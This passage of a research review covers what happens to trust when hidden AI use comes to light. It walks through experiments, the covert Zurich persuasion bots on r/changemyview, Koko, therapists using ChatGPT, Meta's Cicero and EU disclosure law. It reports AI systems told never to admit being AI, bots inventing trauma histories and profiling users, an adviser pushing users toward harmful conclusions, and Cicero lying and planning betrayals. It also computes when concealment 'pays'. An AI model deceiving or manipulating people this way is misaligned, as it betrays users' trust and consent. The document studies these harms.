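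Researchers should ask people how much they trust the mediator, the provider, the other party and the process, before and after the AI's involvement is revealed. They should also record whether people ask to reopen the settlement and whether they use the service again. Payment alone is an ambiguous measure of trust, since Ana might trust nobody involved and still pay because the terms are good or because she fears a lawsuit.

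The study would have to be large. If 80% of people normally pay, it would need about 290 signed settlements per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop to 70%. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, 47% of disputes ended in agreement. At that rate, four groups would need about 2,500 disputes, half as many as Huang and colleagues planned to include.

The ethics of such a study would be harder to manage than the numbers. People would make real concessions without knowing that an AI was involved, which might have changed their minds, and a mediator's professional duties might forbid hiding it. Researchers could ask everyone to agree beforehand to learn some details of the process only later, and let them withdraw from the settlement without penalty once they know. But this warning would put people on their guard, and those most likely to feel betrayed might refuse to take part, so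 the study would probably underestimate the harm done when people find out without warning.

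## Experiments in which AI use comes to light afterwards

Outside disputes, a few experiments have let people form an opinion before revealing that AI was involved. In the most informative one, a public agency kept its readers' trust when it disclosed its use of AI at the start, but lost some of that trust when the disclosure came later. The other experiments measure less. Most fit this pattern, but one seems to contradict it.

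### A health agency exposed by the news

Long and colleagues ran their experiment on posts from the CDC in December 2024. The four posts were about melanoma, strep throat, antibiotics and hearing loss. After each post, participants rated its credibility and answered two questions about its content. They rated the agency itself only after the last post.

The 1,500 participants were in five groups. In two of them, every post had a badge and a caption labeling it as generated or edited by AI. A third group read a denial that AI was involved, and a fourth read nothing about AI. The fifth group also saw ordinary posts, but read the news report about the CDC's hidden AI use before rating the agency.

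The table shows the change compared with people who had not heard that the CDC used AI.

| Outcome | AI disclosed on the posts | AI exposed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the CDC, from 1 to 7 | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.51 |
| Credibility of the posts, from 1 to 7 | −0.18 | Rated before the exposure |
| Odds of answering a question correctly | −17% | Answered before the exposure |

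Late exposure lowered readers' trust in the CDC by half a point more than early disclosure did, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The agency's average trust rating after late exposure was still 5.1, well above the middle of the scale.

Long and colleagues report that disclosure significantly reduced the CDC's trustworthiness, by 0.18 points, but also that early disclosure had no effect on the agency's credibility. Their regression results explain the discrepancy, because the 0.18 is an average across all three groups that learned about the AI. Trustworthiness fell by 0.01 points in each of the two groups told early and by 0.51 in the group told late, which averages to 0.18 if the groups were equal in size. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the late group. Early disclosure may still have reduced the CDC's perceived expertise, since the researchers report that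 loss (0.19 points) only for the three groups combined.

Early disclosure did not clearly make the CDC look more transparent either. Its transparency rating was 0.11 points higher than without disclosure, a difference that could be due to chance. The rating was significantly higher than after late exposure, so early disclosure seems to have prevented a loss without improving the agency's image.

With early disclosure, readers found the posts slightly less credible and learned less from them. Long and colleagues summarize the second effect as 17% less knowledge, but the figure is a drop in the odds of a correct answer. On average, participants answered 79% of the questions correctly, which is odds of about 3.8 to 1. Reducing those odds by 17% gives about 3.1 to 1, or 76%. By this rough calculation, disclosure lowered readers' scores by about a quarter of a question out of eight. The badge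 itself probably did not distract readers, because people who saw a similar badge denying AI use learned as much as people who saw no badge.

These results fit the deception theory, but the half-point loss probably reflects more than a reaction to concealment. The late group had just read an unflattering story about the CDC's general conduct, while the early groups had only seen a label on four posts. No group read bad news about the CDC that was unrelated to AI, or a report that it used AI openly, so the loss may combine the effect of any bad press with the added effect of being caught hiding AI use.

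The experiment was mild in other ways, since the topics were uncontroversial and nobody had confided in the CDC or given anything up because of its posts, as Ana did with her mediator. The researchers measured trust within minutes of the news, so the loss might have faded or grown later.

### Whether exposure also damages the message

Participants in the late group rated the posts before they knew about the AI, so their ratings cannot show whether learning about AI use makes people doubt what they have already read. In Ana's case, the question is whether she would still think the settlement fair after finding out.

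In a second experiment, Long (2025), in *Perceptions of AI-generated news*, compared news articles that named an AI in the byline with articles that concealed their AI use and disclosed it later. Among 997 participants, crediting an AI in the byline, alone or with a human, had no significant effect on credibility, but late disclosure reduced the credibility of both the content and the source. These results are preliminary, but if they hold, hiding AI use only delays the damage to a message's credibility and may make that damage worse.

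The byline result also differs from that for the CDC posts, which lost some credibility when they carried an AI label. How an outlet discloses AI could be part of the reason. In a study of 40 news readers, Prajod and Cools found that disclosure did not always reduce trust, and that the amount of detail mattered.

### Disclosure and exposure at work

In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on trust in people and firms that use AI in their work. In every experiment, participants trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. According to the University of Arizona, students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed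 it.

The researchers then looked for a way to disclose AI use without losing trust. They tried saying that the AI had only proofread the work, and that a human had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. It fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not people already knew that AI was involved. The last finding is surprising, since telling people something they already know should not change their opinion. Perhaps disclosure makes them think about a fact they had ignored, much as Zhu and Molnar's participants ignored the possibility of AI use until something reminded them of it.

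Exposure by a third party reduced trust even more than disclosure did, so people who use AI are trusted most if nobody finds out, less if they disclose it, and least if someone else reveals it. This makes it difficult to decide whether to disclose, because disclosure loses some trust but hiding AI use risks losing more.

In the CDC experiment, early disclosure barely reduced trust in the source. One explanation is that an AI-written post from a large agency breaks no strong expectation, whereas students expect a professor to grade their work and clients pay a designer for her own work. But Schilke and Reimann also found a loss of trust in investment funds, so the difference between individuals and organizations cannot explain everything. Participants in their experiments may also have had little other information to judge by. Most Americans already have an opinion of the CDC, and one badge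 will hardly change it, but AI use is a large part of what people know about a designer if they know only that she does certain work and uses AI for it.

Ana's mediator is more like the designer, because Ana had never met her and expected her to do the work herself. A mediator who discloses AI use on the first day should therefore expect to lose some trust, even though the CDC did not lose any.

### Residents and parents who read AI-written stories

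The closest experiment to public deliberation comes from an American school district with about 50,000 students, which was redrawing the boundaries that decide which school each child attends for the first time in a generation. The plan was highly controversial. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn 2,480 personal experiences shared by residents into short stories. Each story combined several people's experiences as if one person were speaking, and linked to the original comments. The team reviewed the 190 stories the AI produced, dropped 66, edited 44 and left 80 unchanged.

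The researchers interviewed 21 community members, including parents and school staff. Each read two stories and talked about how authentic they seemed. The interviewer asked how they thought the team had made the stories, then explained the AI's part, which some had already guessed, and asked whether this changed their feelings.

Most participants accepted the use of AI. They said that nobody could read so many comments without help, and they were glad that people had checked the results. Only five criticized it, and they did so calmly. One said, "I just don't trust something this important to be done with AI." Another participant was uneasy about the merged narrator, whom he called an "avatar parent".

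The same researchers found stronger reactions in an online experiment with 200 parents across the United States. Each parent read four texts about rezoning. Depending on the group, these were AI-written stories emphasizing experiences, AI-written stories emphasizing opinions, stories that mixed the two, or lightly edited comments from real residents. At the end, the researchers asked participants whether AI had written the texts, told them the truth, and asked whether this changed how they felt.

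Many participants did not mind, because the stories still seemed typical or true to life. Others found them less credible but still useful. Several were upset, and some felt scammed. The researchers did not count how many people had each reaction.

Overney and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. People typing anonymously may be blunter than people talking to a researcher, and the online participants may have thought the AI invented the residents' comments too. The researchers give most weight to context. The interviewees cared about their own schools and knew why someone had to summarize so many comments, while the online participants had no such connection.

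The interviewees had also agreed to give further feedback, and they were speaking to members of the team that had made the stories. Both probably made them more polite. Still, unlike the larger experiments, the interviews come close to a situation in which the people who used AI reveal it themselves after others have formed an opinion. Sixteen of the 21 interviewees raised no objection. But the delay was only a few minutes, and the interviewer gave a reason for using AI when revealing it.

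The reassurance about human review worked better here than it did for Schilke and Reimann, which may be because the tasks differed. Sorting thousands of comments is an obvious job for a machine, and a person who checks the result adds care, whereas a professor could have read a pile of essays himself. Mediation between two people is closer to grading, because Ana and Ben wrote little enough for their mediator to read without help.

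The parents who were upset had mostly read the stories with personal experiences. Before the revelation, stories that emphasized experiences had earned more trust than stories that emphasized opinions, with averages of 3.64 and 3.26 on a five-point scale. A reader can agree with an opinion regardless of who wrote it, but a parent's story about her child gets part of its force from having happened to her, and it loses that force when the reader learns that she is a composite. The content that earns the most trust while the AI is hidden may therefore lose the most trust when people find out. The study only hints at this, because the researchers did not repeat the trust questions after telling participants the truth.

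The share of readers who suspected AI before anyone told them ranged from 33% for opinion-based stories to 48% for mixed ones. Among the parents who had read real residents' comments, 28% suspected AI, so here too some readers doubted human writers.

### After a week of messages

In *The Disclosure Dilemma* and the school study, people spent minutes with texts that were not addressed to them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes a longer and more personal deception. For a week, its 22 participants, most of them from a university, exchanged messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. They believed both partners were human, but one was an AI that the researchers had instructed never to admit being one.

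Participants trusted the AI more than the human partner. Each partner also asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human.

At the end, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI. Some participants were shaken. One had suspected it during the week and asked directly, but believed the partner's reply that he was typing between work projects. This participant later wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Losing a friend is hard to express as a lower score for honesty. Ana did not make a friend, but if the mediator's sympathy helped her through a bad week, part of her reaction might be a similar sense of loss.

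Once they knew that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this mainly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were. Odd moments that people had explained away, such as the partner forgetting their name, now looked like evidence. Another, simpler explanation is that choosing between two partners when one is certainly an AI is much easier than suspecting a single partner unprompted. In either case, people reinterpreted what they had experienced. Ana might look back at her week of messages and conclude that she should have known, or that the mediator's kindness was a technique.

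The researchers measured trust only before the revelation, so how far it fell is unknown. Nakano and colleagues did measure a fall, but nobody in their experiment had hidden anything, and no group knew about the AI use from the start, so the experiment cannot show what concealment adds to the fall.

### When people know about the AI but not its aim

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* found that people who learned an unwelcome fact at the end of a conversation had more of one kind of trust than people who learned it during the conversation. This counts against the view that late revelation is generally worse than early disclosure.

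The 488 participants asked an AI for advice on a topic of their choice, such as managing money. They did not know that the researchers had instructed it to push them toward a harmful conclusion, for instance by encouraging risky financial decisions. After the AI's third reply, 238 participants saw a warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labeled manipulative replies and let them open an explanation of the tactic and its aim. The other 250 saw no warnings.

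The warnings worked. On a 100-point scale, beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the AI's hidden aim without warnings and 3.3 points with them.

After all participants had rated the advice, the researchers told everyone what the AI had been trying to do. Participants then rated the advice again for accuracy, balance, bias and helpfulness, and said whether they planned to act on it. Opinions of the advice fell both among people who had received warnings and among those who had just found out, with larger drops in the second group on three of the five questions. The people who had received warnings still rated the advice worse on every question, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations.

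But the groups differed in more than timing. The interface had shown the first group which phrases were manipulative and why, reply after reply, while the second group got a single explanation at the end. The second group had also been persuaded, and people who have come to agree with advice may find it hard to think it was bad. Participants in that group had also answered the same questions a few minutes earlier and may have wanted to be consistent.

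The result also partly agrees with the CDC experiment, because in both experiments early knowledge did more than late knowledge to change how people judged what they read. In the CDC experiment, early disclosure reduced the credibility of the posts, and late exposure reduced trust in the agency. In the DISARM experiment, the second ratings were of the advice, and people who know of a problem early can read everything that follows with suspicion. Participants rated the adviser's honesty and intentions only before the debriefing, so the DISARM experiment cannot show whether late discovery did more damage to trust in the adviser.

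#### How a hidden aim differs from a hidden AI

A mediator who hides the use of an AI misleads Ana about who wrote the messages, while an adviser that hides its aim misleads the listener about what the advice is for. The hidden aim bears directly on the content. If Ana learns that an AI wrote a fair proposal, she can reread it, and the terms are as fair as before. But if she learns that someone chose the terms to save her employer money, then whoever wrote them, she has a reason to doubt that they are fair.

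Disclosure also has different effects in the two cases. Once Ana knows about the AI, the mediation need no longer be dishonest, and she can decide whether to go on. Once she knows about a harmful aim, the aim is still there, and the sensible response is to stop listening. An early warning about an adviser's bad intentions should therefore reduce trust, and a larger reduction means the warning was more effective. There is little reason to expect the adviser to gain credit for openness, especially since the interface, not the adviser, gave the warning in the experiment.

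The two kinds of secrecy can occur together. Suppose Ana's employer had told the AI to settle complaints quickly and cheaply. Telling her on the first day that an AI would write the messages would still have left those instructions hidden. An experiment on late revelation has to separate the two kinds of secrecy, because many people who discover a hidden AI will ask what it was meant to do, and their distrust may depend on the answer they imagine.

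The DISARM experiment also suggests that what people say at the time may not show how they really react. Participants who had seen the warnings carried on without any sign of resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the AI's motives in fewer than 5%, yet their ratings were much harsher than their replies. The school district's interviewees may likewise have felt some distrust despite seeming calm, and a polite answer to a mediator who reveals an AI halfway through is not reliable evidence that nothing has changed.

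### When hiding the AI protects trust

These experiments make it possible to put rough numbers on a mediator's choice. Let *e* be the trust the mediator loses by disclosing the AI early, *l* the total trust lost if it comes out late, and *p* the chance that it does. As in the earlier calculation for messages, concealment loses less trust on average only if discovery is unlikely enough:

*p* < *e* / *l*

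In the CDC experiment, *e* was 0.01 and *l* was 0.51, so the break-even chance of discovery is about 2%. If the chance were 10%, concealment would reduce trust by 0.051 points on average, five times as much as disclosure. But the estimate of *e* has a standard error of 0.08, so the true loss from early disclosure could plausibly be as high as 0.17 points, which would raise the break-even chance to about a third. The loss could also be zero, in which case concealment would never preserve more trust on average than disclosure.

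In Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's insurance experiment, attitudes toward the insurer fell by 0.90 points when it used AI openly and by 1.27 points when it used AI after denying that it did.

| Experiment | Early loss (*e*) | Late loss (*l*) | Concealment costs less if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues, best estimate | 0.01 | 0.51 | 2% |
| Long and colleagues, highest plausible early loss | 0.17 | 0.51 | 33% |
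| Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla | 0.90 | 1.27 | 71% |

Almost all the variation comes from *e*. Hiding AI use isn't worth the risk when people barely mind it, because there is little to gain, but it can look attractive when they mind a great deal, even if discovery is more likely than not. This is troubling because the people who mind most also have the strongest interest in knowing. Schilke and Reimann found disclosure penalties of 16% to 20%, which suggests that professional services are closer to the insurer than to the CDC. If exposure reduced trust in a designer twice as much as disclosure did, for example, the break-even chance of discovery would be 50%.

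The answer also depends on whose trust the mediator wants to protect, and in what. Disclosure lowered the credibility of the CDC's posts by 0.18 points. For a communicator who valued a point of message credibility as much as a point of source trust, the early loss would be 0.19 and the break-even chance 37%, assuming that exposure does not reduce message credibility. If exposure reduced it by as much as disclosure did, the late loss would be 0.69 and the break-even chance 28%.

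#### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats each case as separate, but a mediator who hides AI use once will probably do it again. If the chance of discovery is 5% per case, the chance of at least one discovery over 20 cases is 64% (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). A single discovery may lead every past client to wonder about their own messages. The CDC story similarly revealed a practice and not just one post.

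The chance of discovery can also change. The researchers write in a summary for the University of Arizona that the threat of exposure can encourage people to follow disclosure rules if employers enforce them strictly with tools such as AI detectors. But detectors make mistakes, so a mediator who writes everything herself could be accused of using AI and find it hard to prove that she didn't.

The losses in the table are also averages from single sessions. If trust recovers more slowly after deception than after an honest disappointment, as it did in Schweitzer and colleagues' trust game, the late loss adds up over months while the early loss fades. An average can also hide a threshold, because a mediator can still work when her clients trust her slightly less but not when they walk out. She may sensibly accept a small, certain loss of trust to avoid a small chance of a walkout, even when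 concealment does better on average. Some of the harm also falls on others, including honest mediators whose clients become suspicious.

But someone who hides AI may want something other than trust. Long and colleagues cite Luo and colleagues' *Machines vs. humans* (2019) on why an organization might avoid or obscure disclosure. In that field experiment, more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from a chatbot or a person. Revealing the chatbot before the conversation cut purchases by about 80%, and revealing it later reduced them less. A company may not care much what customers think after the sale, but a mediator has more reason to care, because the parties still have to keep the agreement.

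The most serious omission is that the formula treats every loss of trust as harmful. In the DISARM experiment, people who received warnings trusted the adviser less and were better off, because they resisted bad advice. Concealment protects some trust that people would withdraw if they knew the facts. Ana might have refused AI mediation, but if nobody tells her that AI was involved, the formula records no loss.

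Finally, the formula compares only early disclosure with silence, but a mediator who has already hidden the AI can still confess. If confessing loses *c* points of trust, it loses less than staying silent only if *p* is greater than *c* / *l*. Suppose that a late confession loses more trust than early disclosure but less than getting caught. In the CDC example, a confession that lost 0.30 points would be worthwhile only if the chance of discovery exceeded 59%, whereas disclosing at the start was worthwhile above 2%. A mediator who cares only about her own reputation could therefore regret hiding the AI and still find it safer to keep quiet. The school interviews suggest that a prompt confession with a good reason may lose little trust, but no experiment has measured *c* for someone who first let people rely on the deception.

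## Real cases in which hidden AI was revealed

Most people in the experiments knew they were in a study and had little to lose. Real cases can show how people react when they discover AI in a place that matters to them. But nobody measured trust before the discovery in any of the cases below, and whoever hid the AI often did something else people could object to.

### An experiment on a debating forum

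On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone who changes their mind can award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. The forum has about 3.8 million subscribers, and its rules require civility and forbid undisclosed AI. In November 2024, a team at the University of Zurich began posting AI-written arguments there from accounts that looked like those of ordinary members. The researchers have never made their names public.

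The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* describes the researchers' method. An AI wrote the comments, and a researcher checked them for harmful content. For some posts, a second AI first read up to 100 earlier posts and comments by the person who started the discussion. It guessed that person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which the first AI then used to tailor its argument. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers' instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, and added that it need not worry about ethics or privacy.

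Over about four months, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, which works out to about 8%. In the draft, which covers part of this material, tailored comments won a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with 3% for human comments. The profiling, which the moderators later criticized especially sharply, therefore made almost no measurable difference to persuasion. The draft's rates exclude more than half of the posts the accounts answered, because those posts had since disappeared from the forum.

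The researchers also wrote that members never raised concerns about AI during the experiment, but some of the accounts were noticed. Ho reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) that Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the team's original 34 accounts within two weeks. Logan MacGregor, a member who later became a moderator, recognized one of the others as a bot but thought it was part of a foreign government's disinformation campaign. He told the podcast Community Signal that he felt bad about not reporting it.

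### What the accounts claimed to be

Many comments included invented personal histories. One account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Another claimed to have been a surrogate mother to support its argument against a ban on paid surrogacy.

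Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of them. In 43% of comments, the account claimed an identity for itself, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of trauma. In 46%, it referred to the identity of the person it was addressing. The 46% figure is probably too high, because one of the published examples is a comment that only mentions teenagers as a group. The accounts rarely cited formal credentials (4% of comments) but often appealed to experience (65%).

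Jaidka and Ahmed compare this with earlier studies of the same forum, in which most human comments made no claim to authority. They did not compare AI and human comments from the same discussions, so the difference could partly reflect the topics of the posts the researchers' accounts replied to. The archive also doesn't show which model wrote each comment, or whether the AI had a profile of the reader.

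The invented lives limit what we can learn from this case about hidden AI. A survivor's account of abuse, like the composite parents' stories in Overney and colleagues' study, loses its force if it isn't true. Members who had changed their minds because of such a story found out both that an AI had written it and that it was false. They would have had the same reason to feel cheated if a human had made it up.

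### How members found out

The researchers wrote to the moderators on March 17, 2025, after they had finished collecting data. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and apologized, but said the topic was important enough to justify the breach. They answered questions quickly and handed over the list of accounts and their ethics documents. They also asked to "debrief" the members.

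The moderators wanted an apology for the study and a promise not to publish it. The researchers refused both, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). On April 26, 40 days after the first message, the moderators told members about the experiment and condemned it.

The moderators learned of the AI from the people who had used it, but the members heard about it from a third party that was already angry. The members' reaction is therefore hard to compare with a reaction to a voluntary confession. For those 40 days, the moderators knew about the AI and the members did not, and some members later asked whether they should have been told sooner.

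Members called the experiment "violating", "shameful" and "infuriating". MacGregor described the mood as collective outrage. One researcher wrote to a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats, and MacGregor removed one from the forum. Reddit banned the remaining accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the researchers and the university.

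### The defense, and what became of the paper

The researchers argued that they could not have done the study openly. In earlier experiments, paid participants knew that someone might try to persuade them, whereas people who meet a malicious bot online have no such warning. The researchers also pointed out that they had posted only 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that receives about 7,000.

This explains why the researchers did not warn each person they wrote to, but not why they never asked the moderators, who could have agreed on the forum's behalf and kept the details secret. The moderators said they would have refused, though they had a list of other studies the forum had supported. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one of them called manipulating members without asking first "a line we cannot accept being crossed."

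The moderators also pointed to a study in which OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method deceives nobody, but unlike the Zurich team's experiment, it can't show how unsuspecting people respond in a live debate. That extra knowledge may not have been worth having, though. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the Zurich team's main finding agreed with what laboratory experiments had already shown.

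The university's ethics committee had called this study "exceptionally challenging" when it reviewed the project. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, yet the draft describes the study as approved by the committee.

After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. But it judged the risks minimal and declined to block publication, arguing that the study's insights were too important to suppress. The moderators feared that a paper in a respected journal would encourage other researchers to experiment on the forum's users.

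The complaint had not persuaded the researchers to give up publication, but publicity did, within days of the moderators' announcement. The researchers also offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. The draft still circulates because Retraction Watch had saved a copy.

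### Which part of it people minded

The moderators complained about the AI itself, the invented identities, the lack of consent, and the profiling of members from their old posts. They also complained that the researchers had added the profiling without a further ethics review.

Nobody has measured how much each complaint contributed to the outrage. In a roughly comparable scandal, Facebook altered some users' news feeds for one week in 2012 to test whether happier or sadder posts would change what they wrote. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person’* reports that the experiment affected more than 689,000 users. They had not knowingly agreed to it either, but no chatbot wrote to them under a false identity.

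Casey Fiesler, who studies ethics and online communities at the University of Colorado Boulder, said that people had been upset with Facebook, but that Reddit's members were more upset and the deception "felt a lot more personal" to them. If she is right, lack of consent alone does not explain the reaction. But we can't tell from this comparison whether the additional anger came from the AI, the false life stories or the profiling. The groups also differed in that members of r/changemyview had built a forum around honest argument, while Facebook's users had no shared forum to defend.

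Readers disagreed about whether authorship mattered. One, commenting on the Retraction Watch article, argued that the words had their effect whoever wrote them, especially as everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym. Another wrote that being persuaded depends on sensing a real person behind the words, and that widespread AI would make them impossible to persuade. Even human strangers on the forum would then be unable to change that reader's mind.

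### Whom people stopped trusting

The discovery affected trust differently in several groups. MacGregor came to believe the researchers had meant well, because they had been open with the moderators after coming forward and everything he could check had proved true. He said most of the moderators disagreed with him. He also admitted to a nagging doubt about what else might be out there, and thought the final apology read as though a communications office had filtered it.

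His reaction shows how an admission can restore some trust in a person's honesty without making up for the original act. The researchers had combined their first apology with a defense of the study and made a fuller one only under public pressure, so the case is weak evidence about what a prompt, unforced apology could have achieved.

Distrust also spread to people who had nothing to do with the experiment. MacGregor regretted that the researchers best placed to help forums deal with AI "are now distrusted because of this experiment". Some members doubted the moderators' account and asked how they could be sure the researchers were real, while others criticized the moderators for protecting the researchers' names. But many members thanked the moderators, so helping to expose the experiment may have raised trust in them.

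The most serious question is whether members still trust one another. Sarah Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether people would now believe they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't believe it. No published study appears to have compared trust or participation before and after the announcement.

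Participation would be fairly easy to count, since posts and comments carry dates, but simply comparing activity before and after the disclosure would be misleading. The experiment began around the 2024 American presidential election, an unusually busy time for the forum, so activity would probably have fallen by the spring anyway. Researchers would need to compare r/changemyview with similar forums over the same months. They could also check whether people who had replied to the fake accounts became less active than other members. Counting comments would still not identify people who stay on the forum but no longer believe what strangers say about their own lives.

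Some consequences did not depend on members' feelings. Reddit said it had improved its tools for detecting fake accounts. According to Social Media Today, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, also announced checks to verify that users are human, which he linked to keeping Reddit human and to new regulation. MacGregor pointed out that any barrier that keeps bots out also makes it harder for people to join.

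### A support service, two therapists and a board game

In three other cases, AI helped or replaced a person but did not invent a traumatic past to win an argument. People's reactions ranged from distress to admiration.

#### Koko

Koko is an online service where people in distress receive short messages of support from other users. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that it had used GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to help support about 4,000 people. Helpers could ask the AI for a draft and then edit or send it. Morris wrote that recipients rated these messages higher than purely human ones, but that the messages stopped working once people learned that AI had helped write them. Koko soon withdrew the feature.

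Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without their consent, and criticism followed quickly. Morris replied that nobody had been chatting directly with the AI, that using it was optional, and that users had known about the feature. If he was right, the AI was less hidden than the critics believed, and much of the outrage was a reaction to how he had announced it.

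Morris's remark matches Yin and colleagues' finding that AI replies lost their advantage in making people feel heard once they were labeled as AI. But Morris published no figures for the drop, so his case adds little to their experiment.

#### Therapists

In September 2025, Laurie Clarke reported in MIT Technology Review on clients who had discovered that their therapists were using ChatGPT. One of them, Declan, found out when his therapist accidentally shared his screen during an online session. Declan watched him type what Declan had just said into ChatGPT and pick from its answers. Another client, Hope, had written to her therapist about the death of her dog. The reply was consoling, but a line from the AI offering a more human and heartfelt version was still at the top.

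Hope, who had gone to therapy partly because she found it hard to trust people, said she felt betrayed and trusted her therapist less. Her therapist explained that she herself had never had a pet and wanted help finding the right words. The reason was innocent, as with John's apology in Khadpe and colleagues' experiments, but knowing it did not give Hope the sympathy she thought she had received.

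These cases are the closest to Ana's because each client had confided in a particular professional. They also raise different objections. Hope had mainly lost confidence in a message, whereas Declan had seen his own words go to an outside company's software during a session. A therapist who disclosed the AI but still entered confidential material without permission would have solved only part of the problem.

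#### Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and often break them. In 2022, Meta entered an AI called Cicero in an anonymous online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people who did not know it was an AI. Its developers reported in *Science* that only one player had voiced a suspicion, in a chat after a game. Meta itself revealed the AI's involvement when it published the results that November.

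No backlash comparable to Reddit's followed. Claes de Graaff, who had played against Cicero, told the New York Times that he was flabbergasted by how genuine it had seemed and that it had lied to him as top players do. The objections came mainly from researchers. In a 2024 survey of AI deception, Peter Park and colleagues argued that Cicero had planned betrayals, although Meta had described it as largely honest. They also noted that it had once explained an absence by saying it was on the phone with a girlfriend.

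The setting probably explains much of the difference. Diplomacy players accept that opponents may lie about alliances, though not necessarily about being human, and only a game is at stake. This fits the theory that hidden AI damages trust most where it breaks a norm. However, the AI was also an impressive opponent, and one player's admiration is little evidence of how the other 81 felt.

### Which discoveries become cases

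The Zurich team, Koko and Meta announced their own use of AI, and the therapists revealed theirs by accident. Nobody exposed any of these cases by recognizing an AI from its writing alone. Tom Bartlett, who wrote about the Reddit experiment for The Atlantic, told NPR (2025) that he didn't think anyone would have known if the researchers had kept quiet. Documented cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often people use AI covertly or how likely they are to be found out, and both estimates would be needed to judge whether hiding AI use benefits the people who do it.

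Journalists also report only some of the cases that are revealed. A client who doesn't mind that her therapist used ChatGPT is unlikely to contact a reporter, and an editor is unlikely to want the story. Published cases must therefore overstate how angry people usually are, though nobody can say by how much.

The same applies to reactions within a single case. The moderators' announcement drew about 1,500 comments. Even if each came from a different person, the commenters would make up 0.04% of the forum's subscribers. Many subscribers are inactive and may never have seen the news, so their silence doesn't show that they didn't mind. The commenters also read one another's angry comments, which may have made some of them angrier and discouraged others from disagreeing.

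Statements from the people the accounts deceived are even harder to find. When MacGregor spoke to Community Signal, it was unclear whether anyone would be able to notify every user who had interacted with the bots. No one appears to have asked the users who awarded the 137 deltas whether they had gone back to their old opinions, or whether they still found the arguments convincing and had only stopped trusting strangers on the forum.

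## What law, mediation practice and AI developers require

European Union law requires an AI that mediates between two people to disclose that it is an AI. A human mediator who reads an AI's drafts and sends them under her own name usually has no such duty, even if the messages are identical. Mediators' codes and AI developers' own rules leave similar gaps. Few of these laws, codes and rules cover messages that a person and an AI produce together.

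### Who must tell whom in the European Union

The main disclosure duties are in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the article's wording as amended in July 2026. Providers must design any AI system "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that people know they are dealing with an AI. People must be told this clearly by the time the interaction begins, so telling them afterwards does not satisfy the law.

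This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The July amendment postponed other parts of the Act but not this one. Akin's *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act* (2026) mentions a short extension for systems that generate audio, images, video or text. The extension applied to a separate duty to mark such content so that software can detect it, and it ended on December 2.

Providers do not have to disclose that a system is an AI if this is obvious to a reasonably observant person, or if the law authorizes the system's use to detect or investigate crime. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit the first exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". The Commission adds that people who know chatbots exist do not necessarily recognize one when they encounter it, which fits Zhu and Molnar's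 finding that readers of an email seldom think of AI unprompted. Ana's employer could rely on this exception for an assistant that trained staff know is an AI, but not for a mediator she believes is human. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Commission also considers some forms of notice insufficient, such as a line in the terms and conditions, a vague word like "assistant", or a general statement that a website's services use AI. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people may be distressed or easily misled, such as in legal assistance or complaints handling. The AI must also identify itself when someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. Bergen and Kraus told their AI mediator not to mention being an AI unless a student asked. A commercial product with the same instructions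 would break the disclosure rule with its first message.

#### The company that makes the AI and the one that uses it

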